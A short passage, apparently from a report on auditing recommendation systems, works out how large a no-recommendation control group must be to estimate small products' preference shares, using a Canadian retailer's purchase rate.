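The random group is the hardest to replace, and it has to be large. If a product's preference share is 1 percent, estimating it with a standard error of 5 percent of its value takes about 40,000 purchases in that group. At the Canadian retailer's rate of 36 purchases per 1,000 visitors in two weeks, the group would need 1.1 million visitors who see no recommendations. A product with a preference share of 0.1 percent would need ten times as many, so for most small sellers the auditor would have to run the test for months or combine similar products.
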